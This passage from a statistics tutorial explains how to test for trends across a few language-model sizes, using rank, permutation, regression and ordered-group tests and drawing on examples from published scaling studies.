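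A longer series makes it easier to see when there is no trend. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, measured how well a simple probe of a model's internal activity could tell test prompts from prompts in real use. The score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Six Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, scored 0.711, 0.791, 0.792, 0.690, 0.754 and 0.730. Seven of the 15 pairs rise and eight fall, the most even split possible. The series changes direction three times, the most common number for six random values. Manek reads the series as evidence against a smooth power law in which awareness grows with size. The series doesn't support such a law, but the order of the scores also doesn't show that the dip at 7 billion parameters is real. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*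 (2026) tested the same six sizes on a different internal measure. Ten of the 15 pairs fell, more than in Manek's series, but the exact two-sided p-value is 0.47. The paper's own test for ordered groups gave 0.21, and the paper reports no trend within the family.

### What ranks throw away

Ranks ignore how far apart the scores are. Manek also tested three Gemma 2 models, asking each one directly whether prompts came from a test. Accuracy fell with model size, from 77 to 61 to 51 per cent. Three scores fall in order by chance one time in six, so the order alone is negligible evidence. But there were 400 questions, and a drop of 26 points is about eight standard errors. The decline across these three trained models is therefore not noise from the choice of questions, though the order doesn't show whether another training run would repeat it. The probe scores also fell in order, but they come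 from the same three models, so the two results aren't independent and their one-in-six probabilities can't be multiplied.

A permutation test can use the scores themselves rather than their ranks. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, demonstrates this on the fuel economy and weight of five cars by recalculating the ordinary correlation for all 120 ways of shuffling one column. In the running example, only swapping 57 and 58 gives a steeper downward slope than the observed order. Those two orderings give a one-sided p-value of 2/120, or 0.017, and the two-sided value is 4/120, or 0.033. The two-sided test on ranks gave 0.083 because the only pair in the wrong order is one point apart, and ranking treats that the same as a ten-point reversal.

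Kendall and Spearman can disagree as well. Suppose six scores fall in order, except that two separate pairs of neighbours are swapped. Kendall's two-sided p-value is 40/720, or 0.056, and Spearman's is 24/720, or 0.033, because Spearman's coefficient gives two small displacements less weight than one large one. Each of these tests is valid under the same null hypothesis, but running several and reporting the smallest p-value is not valid, so the researcher has to pick one test before looking at the scores.

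Software can also understate p-values for so few points. The default p-value in SciPy's *spearmanr*, a widely used Python function, is an approximation that is accurate only for more than 500 observations, according to its documentation. In the documentation's six-point example, the default is 0.072 and the exact value is 0.103. For the running example, the approximation gives 0.037 instead of 0.083, which puts it below the usual threshold of 0.05. For four sizes in perfect order, it gives zero instead of 0.083. Hemerik points out that a valid p-value cannot be zero in practice, since the observed ordering is always one of those counted.

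### When the orderings are not equally likely

The null hypothesis that size makes no difference has to mean more than equal average scores. In Hemerik's five-car example, it requires the shuffled values to be independent draws from one distribution. A scaling plot can violate this condition even if size has no effect on the average score.

Unequal noise can make chance patterns more common. Suppose five models have equal true scores, but the smallest and the largest are far noisier than the three between them. The first and last scores then each land well above or well below the middle three. The chance of a high first score and a low last score is one in four, and the middle three fall in order one time in six. A perfect decline therefore turns up once in 24 plots, compared with once in 120 when the noise is equal. For a two-sided test that rejects only for perfect order, the false-positive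 rate rises from 1.7 to 8.3 per cent. U-shapes also become more common, rising from 12 to 17 per cent.

The noise can also be lopsided. Zhao and colleagues trained six-layer models to form English questions, and the models scored either very high or 0. If 70 per cent of such runs scored 100 and the rest scored 0, their average would be 70. Smaller models clustered around 70 would have the same average, but the larger model would score higher in seven comparisons out of ten.

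Errors that neighbouring sizes share are harder to spot. If models of similar size tend to miss the same questions, their scores move together and the plot looks smoother than it would with independent noise. In an extreme case, the errors accumulate like a random walk, with each step equally likely to go up or down. Five points then form one of the four named shapes half the time instead of a quarter. Real errors are surely less extreme, but the more errors neighbouring sizes share, the more the counts in the first table underestimate how often these shapes appear by chance. The counts still hold, however, if all pairs of models are equally correlated.

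Ties are common among small models. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) found that the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered "Yes" to every one of its survey questions. A model that does this scores exactly 50 per cent on a test with equal numbers of yes and no answers. If three small models all do this and two larger ones score 45 and 40, only 20 distinct orderings are possible, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 0.10, which is higher than the minimum for four untied sizes. Ties at the ceiling have the same effect. Standard formulas for exact p-values assume no ties, and *resampling tutorial 2c*, a guide to SciPy's resampling functions, recommends a permutation test when there are some. Tiny score differences between models that are all guessing break the tie, but the resulting order is just item noise.

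Finally, a researcher who chooses the direction of a one-sided test after seeing the plot doubles its false-positive rate, and choosing the shape afterwards raises it even more. With four sizes, 14 of the 24 possible orderings have one of the four named shapes. Also accepting a rise or fall with one pair of neighbours swapped brings the count to 16, or two thirds.

The same arithmetic can help a researcher who predicts the pattern beforehand. In *The Ignition Index*, Rahbar (2026) studied how abruptly information becomes readable from one layer of a model to the next, and predicted before collecting data that the change would be sharper in larger models within every standard family. The study covered three sizes of GPT-2, four of Pythia and two of Gemma 2. If size made no difference and the families were independent, sharpness would increase with size throughout all three with probability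 1/6 × 1/24 × 1/2, or 1 in 288. No single family had enough sizes to pass a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. The joint prediction could have passed, but the data did not confirm it.

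## How often does a straight line on log-log axes mislead?

A power law is a relation of the form

score = a × Nᵇ,

where N is model size and a and b are constants. Each doubling of size multiplies the score by the same factor, 2ᵇ. If b is −0.1, for example, every doubling lowers the score by about 7 per cent. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log(score) = log(a) + b × log(N),

which describes a straight line with slope b. A log-log plot has logarithmic scales on both axes, so any power law appears on it as a straight line. Researchers often reason in the other direction and take a straight-looking plot as evidence of a power law. They usually quote R², the share of the variance in the plotted values that the line accounts for. It is the square of the ordinary correlation r.

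A straight line on log-log axes can mislead in two ways. There may be no trend, and the points may have lined up by luck. Or the trend may be real but follow some other curve, so the line gives bad predictions for larger models. A high R² is weaker evidence against luck than most people expect when there are few points, and it's hardly any evidence against other curves.

### R-squared from pure noise

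Suppose size has no effect and the plotted scores are independent draws from one normal distribution. If we subtract the average from the n scores, they form a vector in a space of n − 1 dimensions, and the n sizes form another in the same way. The correlation r is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Because the scores are independent draws from one normal distribution, their vector is equally likely to point in any direction.

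With four points the space has three dimensions, and the tip of the arrow lands at random on an ordinary sphere. Archimedes showed that slices of equal thickness cut from a sphere have equal surface area, so every height on the sphere is equally likely. The correlation of four noisy points is therefore uniform between −1 and 1, and a correlation of 0.95 is as likely as one of 0.05. In general, the density of r is proportional to

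(1 − r²)^((n − 4)/2).

With three points, this makes values near −1 and 1 the most common. From five points upwards, values near zero are the most common.

For four points, the chance that R² exceeds 0.9 is 1 − √0.9, or 5.1 per cent. The other figures come from the same density:

| Points | Chance of R² above 0.8 (per cent) | Chance of R² above 0.9 (per cent) | R² needed for two-sided p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
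| 3 | 30 | 20 | 0.994 |
| 4 | 11 | 5.1 | 0.903 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 0.771 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.658 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.569 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.500 |

These chances depend heavily on the number of points, but not on the size of the noise or the spacing of the models. Readers can therefore learn little from an R² quoted without the number of points. An R² of 0.8 is weak evidence of a trend with four models but strong evidence with eight.

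### The running example as a regression

In the running example, a straight line fitted to accuracy against the logarithm of size has a slope of −2 points per step and an R² of 0.87. The slope has a standard error of 0.45, and dividing the slope by this error gives t = −4.5. Five points and two fitted constants leave three degrees of freedom, so the two-sided p-value is 0.021. For the same data, counting pairs gave a p-value of 0.083, and shuffling the scores gave 0.033.

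Unlike a calculation from item noise alone, the regression includes run noise in the scatter around the line, so its p-value is relevant to the recipe as well as to the five released models. But it assumes that the errors are independent, normal and equally large at every size, and five points are far too few to check these assumptions.

The assumption of normal noise is also why regression can find a significant trend in four scores, where rank tests cannot, because it allows arbitrarily small p-values. If the noise isn't normal, those p-values may be misleading. In the extreme version of the earlier example, where the smallest and largest of five equal models are far noisier than the rest, regression finds a significant slope about 15 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent.

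Putting accuracy on a logarithmic scale too changes little, because accuracy only ranges from 53 to 62 per cent and a logarithmic scale is nearly linear over such a narrow range. The exponent is −0.03 and R² is 0.86.

### Floors, dropped points and transformations

Many scaling studies add a third constant, a floor c that the score approaches as models grow:

score = c + a × N⁻ᵇ.

Fitting a curve that levels off is often reasonable, since a model's error may never reach zero. But each extra constant uses up a degree of freedom and lets the curve follow noise more closely. When the sizes are equally spaced and the data are pure noise, the best-fitting curve that levels off at the large end has an R² above 0.9 in about 12 per cent of four-point plots, compared with 5 per cent for a straight line. With five points, the rates are about 4 per cent and 1.4 per cent. A quadratic, which can also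 change direction, exceeds 0.9 in 32 per cent of four-point plots and 10 per cent of five-point plots.

Dropping a point can mislead more than adding a constant. Without the 3-billion-parameter model, the running example has an R² of 0.994 and a p-value of 0.003. The evidence appears seven times stronger, even though we removed a fifth of the data.

Dropping a point can be justified, for instance if the smallest models are too small to learn the task at all. But deciding after seeing the plot makes a good fit more likely to arise by chance. If a researcher with five noisy points reports either all of them or only those from the four largest models, whichever fits better, the chance of an R² above 0.9 rises from 1.4 per cent to between 5 and 6.5 per cent.

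Transformations matter most when some scores are close to zero. On a test of 500 questions, a true accuracy of 50 per cent has a standard error of 2.2 points, which is 4 per cent of its value. A true accuracy of 2 per cent has a standard error of only 0.6 points, but that is 31 per cent of its value. On a logarithmic scale the low score is therefore seven times as noisy, yet an ordinary regression gives it the same weight as the others. If it belongs to the smallest or largest model, it has the most influence on the slope.

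*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling. Some teams dropped their smallest models, others removed outliers, and many took logarithms and fitted a straight line, which the survey advises against because it exaggerates errors at small values. Forty-five of the papers fitted a scaling law, but only 28 described how. Many did not report the number of points they fitted, and those that did used anywhere from four to several hundred. Li and colleagues also varied such choices on three sets of training runs, and every kind of choice they tried affected the final fit. Most of the surveyed papers fit a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, which is usually much less noisy than accuracy on a short test, so the same choices should matter more when fitting accuracy.

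### Many curves fit the same points

Suppose that the decline in the running example is real. Here are five curves fitted to it, with R² measured on the accuracy scale in every case so that the values are comparable:

| Curve | Fitted constants | R² | Predicted accuracy at 100 billion (per cent) | At 1 trillion (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in log size | 2 | 0.870 | 50 | 46 |
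| Power law in accuracy | 2 | 0.866 | 50 | 47 |
| Power law in error rate | 2 | 0.873 | 49 | 44 |
| Quadratic in log size | 3 | 0.876 | 48 | 41 |
| Ceiling minus a power law | 3 | 0.878 | 46 | 35 |

The R² values are all within about 0.01 of each other, but the predictions for a trillion parameters range from 35 to 47 per cent. Accuracy and error rate add up to 100 per cent, so they can't both follow exact power laws, yet a straight line fits either one fairly well on log-log axes.

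A roughly straight log-log plot is necessary for a power law but not sufficient, and a high R² is no evidence for one, because curves that are not power laws also produce high values. The standard source for this warning is *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007), which studies how often values of each size occur, as with the populations of cities, rather than how one quantity changes with another. Some of its technical objections to fitting lines apply only to such distributions, but these two conclusions also apply to scaling plots.

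Clauset and colleagues recommend two checks. The first is to simulate data from the fitted power law and see whether the real data deviate from it more than the simulated data do. The second is to compare the power law directly with other plausible forms. Of 24 data sets that people had conjectured to follow power laws, only one, the frequencies of words, fit a power law well and had no plausible rival among the forms they tried. In a simulated example, the first check could not reject a power law for data from two quite different distributions when there were 100 observations or fewer. Passing that check would therefore be little evidence that a five-point scaling plot follows a power law, because almost any smooth curve would pass too.

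More data helps less than one might hope. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) examined four published sets of training runs using the usual five-constant formula, in which loss depends on both model size and the amount of training data. Standard software searches for the best constants from many starting points and returns one answer. Mlodozeniec and Frei looked for other constants that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the largest training computation in the data, the resulting curves' estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146.

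Some of that disagreement came from poor searching, since the standard answers had fitting errors 2 to 180 per cent above the minimum. Better searching doesn't remove the problem, however, because two curves within 1 per cent of the best possible fit to a synthetic data set still disagreed by a factor of 75.

### Judging a trend by eye

Readers of scaling papers often judge a trend just by looking at the plot. Reviewers for the Inverse Scaling Prize did something similar when they assessed how straight and steep a trend was. None of the experiments below used scaling plots, so nobody knows how often people see false trends in such plots.

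The closest evidence comes from psychology, where therapists and researchers plot one person's behaviour before and after a treatment and judge by eye whether it worked. These graphs have few points and are noisy. Matyas and Greenwood (1990), in *Visual analysis of single-case time series*, found that trained judges saw effects that weren't there in 16 to 84 per cent of cases, depending on the graphs, and missed real effects in 0 to 22 per cent. False alarms increased with random variation and with positive autocorrelation, where an error at one time tends to persist at the next. On a scaling plot, the nearest equivalent to autocorrelation would be errors shared by neighbouring model sizes or by checkpoints from one training run.

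Other researchers often discounted this result because of its methods. Bishara, Peller and Galuska (2021), in *Misjudgment of interrupted time-series graphs due to serial dependence*, repeated the study with methods that addressed these objections, and also attributed misjudgement to errors that persist over time. Even experts disagree with each other about graphs. In *Machine learning to analyze single‐case graphs*, Lanovaz and Hranchuk (2021) gave 1,024 simulated graphs to five expert raters, who on average agreed with each other on only 75 per cent of them.

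These people were looking for a change at a known moment, which is a slightly different task from looking for a slope. Most experiments on slopes don't test whether people can tell that a trend exists. In *Regression by Eye*, Correll and Heer (2017) asked participants to estimate a trend's slope or curvature. In *Beware of Validation by Eye*, Braun, Chang and colleagues (2024) found that people who judged a trend line already drawn were less accurate than people who placed the line themselves. Published scaling plots nearly always include the fitted line, so readers are usually judging a line already drawn.

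*Eye Fitting Straight Lines in the Modern Era* describes the line-up protocol as a way to study how people read charts, but the protocol can also serve as a statistical test of a pattern seen by eye. A researcher hides the real plot among, say, 19 decoys that contain only noise, and asks someone who hasn't seen the data to pick the odd one out. If the real plot is no different from the decoys, that person has a 1 in 20 chance of picking it.

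With few models, however, a decoy can easily show as strong a trend as the real plot. If we make decoys for the running example by shuffling its five scores, one in 30 has a slope at least as steep as the real one, upward or downward. A set of 19 decoys contains at least one of these almost half the time, so we learn very little when a viewer fails to find the real plot.

### What happens with real scaling data

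In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) plotted performance on 46 tasks from an earlier study against models' loss on held-out text, a common substitute for scale. They found that, after a suitable transformation, the results for 18 tasks (39 per cent) fell close to a straight line, and they classified the other 28 as inverse, nonmonotonic, noisy, trendless or "breakthrough", meaning a sudden improvement.

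The true relation may be regular in some of the 61 per cent of cases that looked irregular, because a task can look noisy when it has too few questions, or trendless when the models are too similar. Lourie and colleagues report that BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one group of models but a clearer one in another group that covered a wider range of losses. CommonsenseQA, another question-answering test, changed direction in one study and followed a clean line in the other, where details such as the number of answer choices were different. The 39 per cent figure is best taken as evidence that a straight line on one task is weak grounds for expecting one on another.

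Much simpler models gave the opposite result. In *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (Ding, 2026), 127 members of a graduate course followed one protocol on 18 data sets. They trained standard methods, such as random forests, on seven amounts of data and fitted a power law with a floor to each set of seven errors. R² exceeded 0.8 in 77.7 per cent of the 1,648 fits. Noise alone would produce so high an R² in roughly 1 per cent of seven-point fits, so most of these trends are real. The poor fits were concentrated in particular methods. Only 24 per cent of lasso regression fits exceeded 0.8, partly because with little data the method predicted the average every time, whatever the inputs.

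Even good fits gave somewhat different constants when different students did the analysis. The protocol fixed the random seed, but students made their own decisions about things like missing values, and the exponent varied by about 14 per cent on average between people analysing the same data with the same method. One fit, to a data set of 1,000 rows, implied that a model would need 2.8 billion rows to reach a target error. Ding flags the 2.8 billion figure as unreliable.

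Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, set a much stricter standard. They trained small language models on eight amounts of text, from 25,000 to 3.2 million words, including transcripts of speech around young children. Before looking at the results, they wrote down five criteria that a power law with a floor would have to meet. The criteria covered the precision of the exponent, comparison with two other curves, the pattern of errors, prediction of left-out points, and agreement between repeated samples of the text.

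None of the main fits met the criteria, though one had an R² of 0.965, which many papers would present as a success. Feng and Frank left out each of the eight data sizes in turn and predicted it from the other seven. The criteria required seven of the eight predictions to fall within two standard deviations, but in representative analyses no more than two did.

The power law also lost to a simpler log-linear curve on AICc, a measure that rewards close fit and penalises extra constants (lower is better). The values were 71.9 and 58.5. If k is the number of estimated quantities, the penalty is

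2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1),

so the extra constant accounts for 6 to 9 points of the gap, depending on whether the amount of noise counts as an estimated quantity. Nobody would look at these results and doubt that more text helps. They reject one description of how it helps, and Feng and Frank note that a power law might still hold with other training methods.

With only five model sizes, AICc cannot compare a three-constant curve with any other curve if the amount of noise is also unknown. The three constants and the noise give k = 4, so with n = 5 the penalty formula divides by zero.

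### A case to assess: contextual entrainment

*Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) gives enough raw numbers to check a typical claim. It studies contextual entrainment, a language model's tendency to favor a word because it appeared earlier in the text. The study measured how much a sentence placed before a factual question raised the model's internal score for a wrong answer. Across seven Cerebras-GPT models from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, the boost from a false statement fell from 9.69 to 2.30, while the boost from a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97.

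The paper counts a log-log fit as strong evidence for a power law if R² exceeds 0.8 and p is below 0.01. These are nearly the same requirement, because R² and the number of points determine p. With seven points, a p-value of 0.01 corresponds to an R² of 0.76. In Cerebras-GPT, the fits for all four types of context met both thresholds. In the six Pythia models, the fit for related true statements narrowly missed the p-value threshold, at 0.011.

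The evidence for the direction of each trend is good. In Cerebras-GPT, at most two of the 21 pairs of models are out of order in any context, and an exact two-sided test on these counts gives p-values from 0.0004 to 0.011. The directions were the same in Pythia. With about a million examples per context, noise from the choice of examples is probably small, although the examples cover only 47 kinds of fact.

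The evidence for a power law is much weaker. The paper reports no comparison with other curves, but its raw values allow one. Here is the published R² next to that of a straight line with only the size axis logarithmic:

| Context | Power law (log-log) | Straight line in log size |
|---|---|---|
| Related true statement | 0.977 | 0.972 |
| False statement | 0.926 | 0.926 |
| Irrelevant true statement | 0.879 | 0.883 |
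| Random word | 0.905 | 0.906 |

The straight line in log size would also pass the paper's rule in every context, so the rule can't distinguish between the two forms. The two columns measure fit on different scales, so small differences between them mean nothing.

For false statements, the boosts for the three largest models are 2.46, 2.77 and 2.30, which looks more like levelling off than a steady decline. A line that falls until about 3 billion parameters and then stays flat has an R² of 0.99 on the original scale, compared with 0.96 for the power law. But the flattened line needs an extra constant, and with only seven points the AICc penalty for that constant is large enough to give the power law a slightly better score. For a model of 130 billion parameters, the power law predicts a boost of about 1.0 and the flattened line predicts 2.5. The straight line in log size predicts −2.4, which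 would mean that a false statement makes the model less likely to repeat the error.

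## What do tests for ordered groups show, and what do they leave open?

The regressions and rank tests so far used one number per model, but behind the five scores in the running example are 2,500 right or wrong answers. An order-restricted test combines the individual answers with the known order of the model sizes. If p₁ to p₅ are the true accuracies from the smallest model to the largest, the hypotheses for inverse scaling are

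H₀: p₁ = p₂ = p₃ = p₄ = p₅

H₁: p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ p₃ ≥ p₄ ≥ p₅, with at least one strict inequality.

An unordered test makes a useful comparison. The ordinary chi-squared statistic for n questions per model and an overall accuracy of p̄ is

X² = n × Σ(pⱼ − p̄)² / (p̄(1 − p̄)),

where pⱼ now stands for the observed accuracies. This is 9.44 for the running example, with four degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.051. Any shuffling of the five scores would give the same result, because the statistic ignores which score belongs to which size.

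*How do Scaling Laws Apply to Knowledge Graph Engineering Tasks?* (2025) sorted language models into four size groups and compared them with the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ignores the order of the groups. The groups differed significantly on every version of every task (p < 0.001). Because the test doesn't show the direction of a difference, the paper then compared the groups in pairs. In most of the significant differences, the larger models did better, but on two versions of one task, a group of larger models did worse than a group of smaller ones.

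### The Cochran-Armitage test

The Cochran-Armitage test fits a straight line to the proportions and tests whether its slope is zero. The researcher gives each group a number, called its score, to represent its position. For five equally spaced sizes the centred scores cⱼ are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and with equal numbers of questions

z = Σcⱼpⱼ / √(p̄(1 − p̄) × Σcⱼ²/n).

In the running example, the test statistic is −0.2/0.0698 = −2.87, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.004. The evidence looks much stronger than in the unordered test because the Cochran-Armitage test is designed to detect one pattern, and the data happen to be close to it.

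According to the Stata manual, the ordinary chi-squared statistic splits into z² and a remainder that measures departure from the line. Here the statistic is 9.44, with z² equal to 8.21 and a remainder of 1.23. The remainder has three degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.75, so these data give no reason to prefer a curve. They don't establish a straight line either, as the earlier comparison of five fitted curves showed.

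The choice of scores can affect the result. Stata's manual gives the example of a fictional trial of a migraine drug in which 60, 54, 58.5 and 68.5 per cent of patients get relief at four increasing doses. The p-value is 0.053 with equally spaced scores and 0.021 with scores of 1, 4, 9 and 16. The manual cautions against using the command to search for the trend with the smallest p-value. On a scaling plot, the logarithm of model size is the natural choice. Using raw parameter counts in the running example would raise the p-value only from 0.004 to 0.006, but the slope would depend mostly on the 10-billion-parameter model.

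### Jonckheere-Terpstra and repeated training runs

The Jonckheere-Terpstra test needs only the order of the groups. It compares every observation at one size with every observation at each larger size. If Uᵢⱼ is the number of pairs in which the observation from the larger size j is higher than the one from size i, counting ties as a half, then

JT = sum of Uᵢⱼ over all pairs of sizes with i < j.

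The null hypothesis is that the observations at every size come from the same distribution. With N observations in total and nⱼ at size j, the expected value of JT under this hypothesis is (N² − Σnⱼ²)/4. A value well below that indicates a decline.

The running example has 2.5 million pairs of answers from different models. In 659,575 pairs the smaller model is right and the larger one wrong, in 559,575 the reverse is true, and the rest are ties. A test based on these counts adds nothing to the previous test, since the two give the same result when the groups are equal in size and equally spaced, according to Penn State's course notes *Safety and Efficacy (Phase II) Studies*.

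Jonckheere-Terpstra is more useful when the observations are training runs. With one run per size, it reduces to Kendall's count of rising and falling pairs. Suppose the developer retrains all five models in the running example and the new runs score 63, 59, 61, 55 and 54 per cent. Together with the original runs, they give 40 pairs of runs from different sizes, and the larger model scores lower in 37 of them. Ten scores can be divided among five sizes, two to each, in 113,400 ways, of which 54 have at least 37 falling pairs. The exact two-sided p-value is therefore 108/113,400, or about 0.001. The result is evidence about the recipe, because the test compares complete training runs. With only four sizes, a second run at each size lowers the smallest possible p-value from 0.083 to 0.0008.

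Exact counting matters with so few observations, because normal approximations can be badly wrong. *npordtests* (Altunkaynak and Gamgam, 2020) demonstrates eight ordered tests in the statistics language R, using normal approximations. On 16 values in four groups, the Jonckheere-Terpstra test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.016. The Terpstra-Magel test forms every possible set of one value from each group and counts how many sets are in perfect order. Its p-value on the same data is 0.00000002, which can't be correct. Even a perfect separation of the four groups would have a probability of about 0.000000016 by chance, and these data are far from perfectly separated, with only 78 of the 256 sets in order.

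### Page's test for shared questions

The calculations on individual answers so far treat the five models' answers as independent, although the models normally answer the same questions. Page's test allows for this by treating each question as a block. The researcher ranks the five models' results on each question, from worst to best, and adds up the ranks of each model over all the questions. If Rⱼ is the total for the j-th smallest model,

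L = 1 × R₁ + 2 × R₂ + … + k × Rₖ.

Under the null hypothesis, every ordering of the models' results on a given question is equally likely. With n questions and k models, the expected value of L is nk(k + 1)²/4, which is 22,500 for the running example.

Right-or-wrong answers produce many ties, and tied models share the average of their ranks. L is then 22,250. If the correlation between any two models' answers is 0.5, as assumed earlier, L is 4.0 standard deviations below its expected value, for a two-sided p-value of about 0.00005. The researcher has to use a version of the test that corrects for ties, because the standard formula is for data without ties and would give 2.2 standard deviations and a p-value of 0.025. Like any paired comparison, Page's test requires the models' answers to individual questions.

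The blocks can also be whole tasks. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) used a blocked trend test with four subject domains as equally weighted blocks. The ordered groups were three levels of a training setting, and the paper repeated the test at five model sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Nine of the ten trends tested were significant. Blocking by domain guards against a trend that comes from a single domain, but not against an unlucky training run if the same trained model answers in all four domains, because that run could lower all four scores.

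### Isotonic regression and Bartholomew's test

The Cochran-Armitage test looks for a particular shape. Bartholomew's test allows any shape that never reverses, and it starts from isotonic regression, the best-fitting curve of that kind. The usual method of finding this curve is called pooling adjacent violators. For a decline, it works as follows:

1. Compare each score with the next.
2. If a score is lower than the one after it, replace both with their average, weighted by the number of questions.
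3. Treat the pooled scores as one block and repeat until no block is lower than the next.

In the running example, 62, 60 and 57 are in order, but 57 is followed by 58. Pooling gives 57.5 for both, which is below 60 and above 53, so the procedure stops there. The fitted values are 62, 60, 57.5, 57.5 and 53. (The algorithm printed by Martin, Mata and Pardo (2014), in *Wald type and Phi-divergence based test-statistics for isotonic binomial proportions*, has a slip in its weights, which divide by the total sample instead of the two groups' combined size, but their worked example uses the correct ones.)

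Bartholomew's statistic has the same form as the ordinary chi-squared statistic, with the fitted values in place of the observed ones:

X̄² = n × Σ(fitted valueⱼ − p̄)² / (p̄(1 − p̄)) = 9.34.

The p-value does not come from the ordinary chi-squared distribution. When size has no effect, pooling usually merges several of the noisy scores, and the number of blocks that remain is itself random. If m blocks remain, the statistic behaves like a chi-squared variable with m − 1 degrees of freedom. Its overall distribution is therefore a mixture, known as chi-bar-squared, whose weights are the chances of ending up with each number of blocks. Chacko, in the *Annals of Mathematical Statistics*, derived explicit weights for groups of equal size. They also follow from a simple rule. If P(m, k) is the chance that k groups leave m blocks,

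P(m, k) = P(m − 1, k − 1)/k + P(m, k − 1) × (k − 1)/k.

For five model sizes with the same number of questions, this gives:

| Blocks left after pooling | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance under the null hypothesis (per cent) | 20 | 41.7 | 29.2 | 8.3 | 0.8 |
| Degrees of freedom | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Chance of a value of 9.34 or more (per cent) | 0 | 0.22 | 0.94 | 2.5 | 5.3 |

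Five blocks remain only if the scores already fall at every step, which happens one time in 120. Multiplying each entry in the second row by the matching entry in the fourth and adding the products gives a p-value of 0.006.

The tests give these results on the running example:

| Test | Statistic | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unordered chi-squared | 9.44 | – | 0.051 |
| Bartholomew | 9.34 | 0.006 | 0.012 |
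| Cochran-Armitage | −2.87 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Page, with correlation 0.5 | −4.0 | 0.00003 | 0.00005 |

Bartholomew's p-value is naturally one-sided because the researcher chooses between a falling curve and a rising one before fitting. The two-sided figure in the table is double that value. Software often reports a two-sided p-value for Cochran-Armitage, and comparing Bartholomew's one-sided 0.006 with the two-sided Cochran-Armitage value of 0.004 makes the two tests look closer than they are.

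All these p-values except the one for Page's test treat the samples as independent, and all rely on large-sample approximations. Martin and colleagues show how much such approximations can differ when events are rare. In their example, which compares a type of birth defect across four groups of mothers by alcohol consumption, the two heaviest-drinking groups had only five and two affected children. Bartholomew's test gave a p-value of 0.009, the likelihood-ratio test 0.041 and one Wald-type test 0.17, although all three have the same distribution in large samples.

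Accuracies between 40 and 60 per cent on 500 questions do not cause this problem, and the likelihood-ratio statistic for the running example is 9.33, almost identical to Bartholomew's. For a benchmark with few questions, or one on which models score close to 0 or 100 per cent, Wilding (2014) describes exact versions of Bartholomew's test that keep the false-positive rate below the chosen level.

### Williams' test and MCP-Mod

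Drug trials often have only three to five dose groups, about as many as there are model sizes in a scaling plot, and statisticians have methods for finding a trend across them. Williams' test compares each dose with a control group that receives none. It assumes that the effect never reverses as the dose increases, so it first applies isotonic regression to the dose groups. It then compares the highest dose with the control. If the difference is significant, it tests the next dose down, and it continues until a difference is not significant. The lowest dose that differs significantly from the control is called the minimum effective dose.

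In the running example, the smallest model can serve as the control. The 10-billion model is 9 points, or 2.9 standard errors, below it. The critical value is about 1.8, based on Williams' figures as listed in *An Algorithm to Estimate Monotone Normal Means* (2008). The 3-billion model's fitted value of 57.5 is 4.5 points below the control, or only 1.4 standard errors, so the procedure stops there, having shown only the largest model to be worse than the smallest.

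A newer form of Williams' test compares the control with the highest dose, then with the average of the two highest, and so on, and uses the largest of the standardised differences. The overview *Claiming trend in toxicological and pharmacological dose-response studies* (2020) recommends this form partly because it gives easily interpreted confidence intervals, and notes that it can also detect some patterns that are not entirely monotonic. It is therefore a good test for a direction claim but a poor one for an every-step claim. For scaling, the smallest model in a family is also a less natural control than a placebo group, and if it happened to train well, every comparison would exaggerate the decline.

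MCP-Mod (multiple comparison procedure and modelling) tests whether there is a trend before estimating its shape. Before the trial, the researchers list several plausible dose-response curves. For each curve, they find the weighted combination of group averages that would best detect it. They then test the largest of the resulting statistics against a threshold that accounts for testing several curves. They select a curve, or average several, and use it to estimate a dose only if this test is significant.

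The running example can be tested against three candidate shapes: a steady decline, a single drop after the smallest model, and a single drop before the largest. The test statistics are 2.87, 2.03 and 2.53. The one-sided p-value for the largest statistic, corrected for testing three shapes, is between 0.002 and 0.006, so the first stage finds a decline. The second stage would favour the steady decline only slightly. With five points, it would have the same problem as the fitted curves in the previous section.

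The first stage is still worth having. In *Trend tests for the evaluation of exposure-response relationships in epidemiological exposure studies*, Hothorn, Vaeth and Hothorn (2009) simulated three groups and compared a test of this kind with using an information criterion, similar to AICc, to choose the best shape directly. When the groups were truly equal, the criterion correctly gave "no trend" in only 76 per cent of simulations and gave a false trend in the rest.

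Scaling studies can use the arithmetic of these methods, but they usually lack an important condition, which is having many randomly assigned subjects at each level. In a dose-response trial, as Penn State's notes describe, researchers assign patients to doses at random. A group might contain 100 patients, each responding separately, and randomisation tends to balance their other differences across the groups. A model size is usually represented by one training run. The closest medical equivalent to the running example would be a trial with one patient at each dose and 500 measurements of each patient. Those measurements could establish precisely that the fifth patient is worse off than the first, but the reason might have nothing to do with the drug.

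### Which test has the most power?

The best test depends on the true shape of the trend, as Hothorn and colleagues emphasise. If only the highest group differs, the best test compares it with the average of all the others, but that test is weak if the whole change occurs at the first step.

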